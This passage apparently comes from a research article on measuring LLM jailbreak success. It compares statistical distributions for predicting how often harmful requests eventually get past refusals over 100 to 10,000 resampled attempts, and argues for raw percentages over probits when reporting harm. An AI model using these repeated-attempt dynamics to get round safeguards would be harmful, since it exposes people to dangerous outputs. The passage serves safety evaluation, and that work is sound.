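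The table compares four possible distributions of risk, calculated for this reference. Each gives an average success rate of 1% on one attempt and 30.5% within 100 attempts. With two groups, 32% of requests have a 3.1% chance of success per attempt and the rest never succeed. In the normal-liability column, the requests' effects on liability and the sampling noise are both normally distributed, as in the refusal equation. With a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the success probability is normally distributed.

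| Attempts | Two groups | Beta | Normal liability | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| 1,000 | 31.8% | 54.7% | 62.9% | 70.5% |
| 10,000 | 31.8% | 71.3% | 85.8% | 94.9% |

A researcher with only 100 attempts could hardly distinguish these distributions, but their predictions for 10,000 attempts range from 32% to 95%. Normal liability falls between the beta and log-normal distributions. Logistic sampling noise, instead of normal, would give a column close to the log-normal one, because the log-odds of a very small probability nearly equal its logarithm.

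Biroli compared the beta and log-normal distributions using 400 harmful requests and two Qwen models. Biroli based both predictions on at most 100 randomly altered versions of each request and checked them against up to 10,000. The log-normal prediction of the share of requests that had still not succeeded was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models, while the beta prediction was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. The log-normal also did better with labels from a stricter judge.

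These results fit a normal liability with logistic noise better than a beta distribution, but the evidence from the far tail is limited. For the smaller model, the two predictions diverged only when fewer than 0.1% of requests remained, which is less than one request out of 400. The curve there depends almost entirely on the hardest request in the benchmark. Biroli also didn't test normal liability with normal noise, the version Falconer's method assumes.

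Feng and colleagues' accurate predictions don't contradict this, because the team measured errors in percentage points. If only 2% of requests have failed on every attempt so far, a twofold error in that share is one or two points.

If the two-group distribution is right, the success rate will eventually stop rising. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, it still rose from 66.9% after 200 attempts to 75.2% after 1,000. Under Biroli's stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. We can't tell from zero successes whether these requests are immune or just have a very low risk.

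### The case for raw percentages

Expected harm depends on the percentage of harmful requests a model answers. In the earlier comparison, a one-probit loss means about 17,000 more answers per million harmful requests from the model that started at 99.9% refusal, and 341,000 more from the one that started at 84.1%. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that difference.

Averaging probits can also understate harm. If a model complies with 0.1% of one kind of harmful request and 10% of another, and the two are equally common, it complies with 5.05% overall, but the average of the two probits corresponds to a compliance rate of only 1.4%.

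Percentages are also easier to understand than probits. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with and without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, or about 76 more per thousand prompts. Few readers could interpret the same increase expressed as 0.33 probits.

A difference in percentage points is also less sensitive to some judge errors. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. If a judge does this equally often with and without jailbreaks, it adds the same constant to both rates. The constant cancels when we subtract one rate from the other, leaving the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's hit rate and its false-positive rate. The constant doesn't cancel in probits. But Chouldechova and colleagues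 point out that some jailbreaks may produce more of the garbled or invented answers that judges mistake for successes, which would bias comparisons on both scales.

The scale can also affect whether two influences appear to interact. In the parallel-shift example, fine-tuning and the difficulty of a request interacted strongly in percentage points but not at all in probits. The reverse can also happen. The blank picture's effect on MiMo was nearly uniform in percentage points but not in probits.

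The extra harm is real even when there is no interaction in probits. In the parallel-shift example, the fine-tuned model answers about 32 more hard requests per hundred than the separate effects of fine-tuning and difficulty, added in percentage points, would predict. Only an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect, like the one between base model and Hindi fine-tuning, is certain to appear on both scales.
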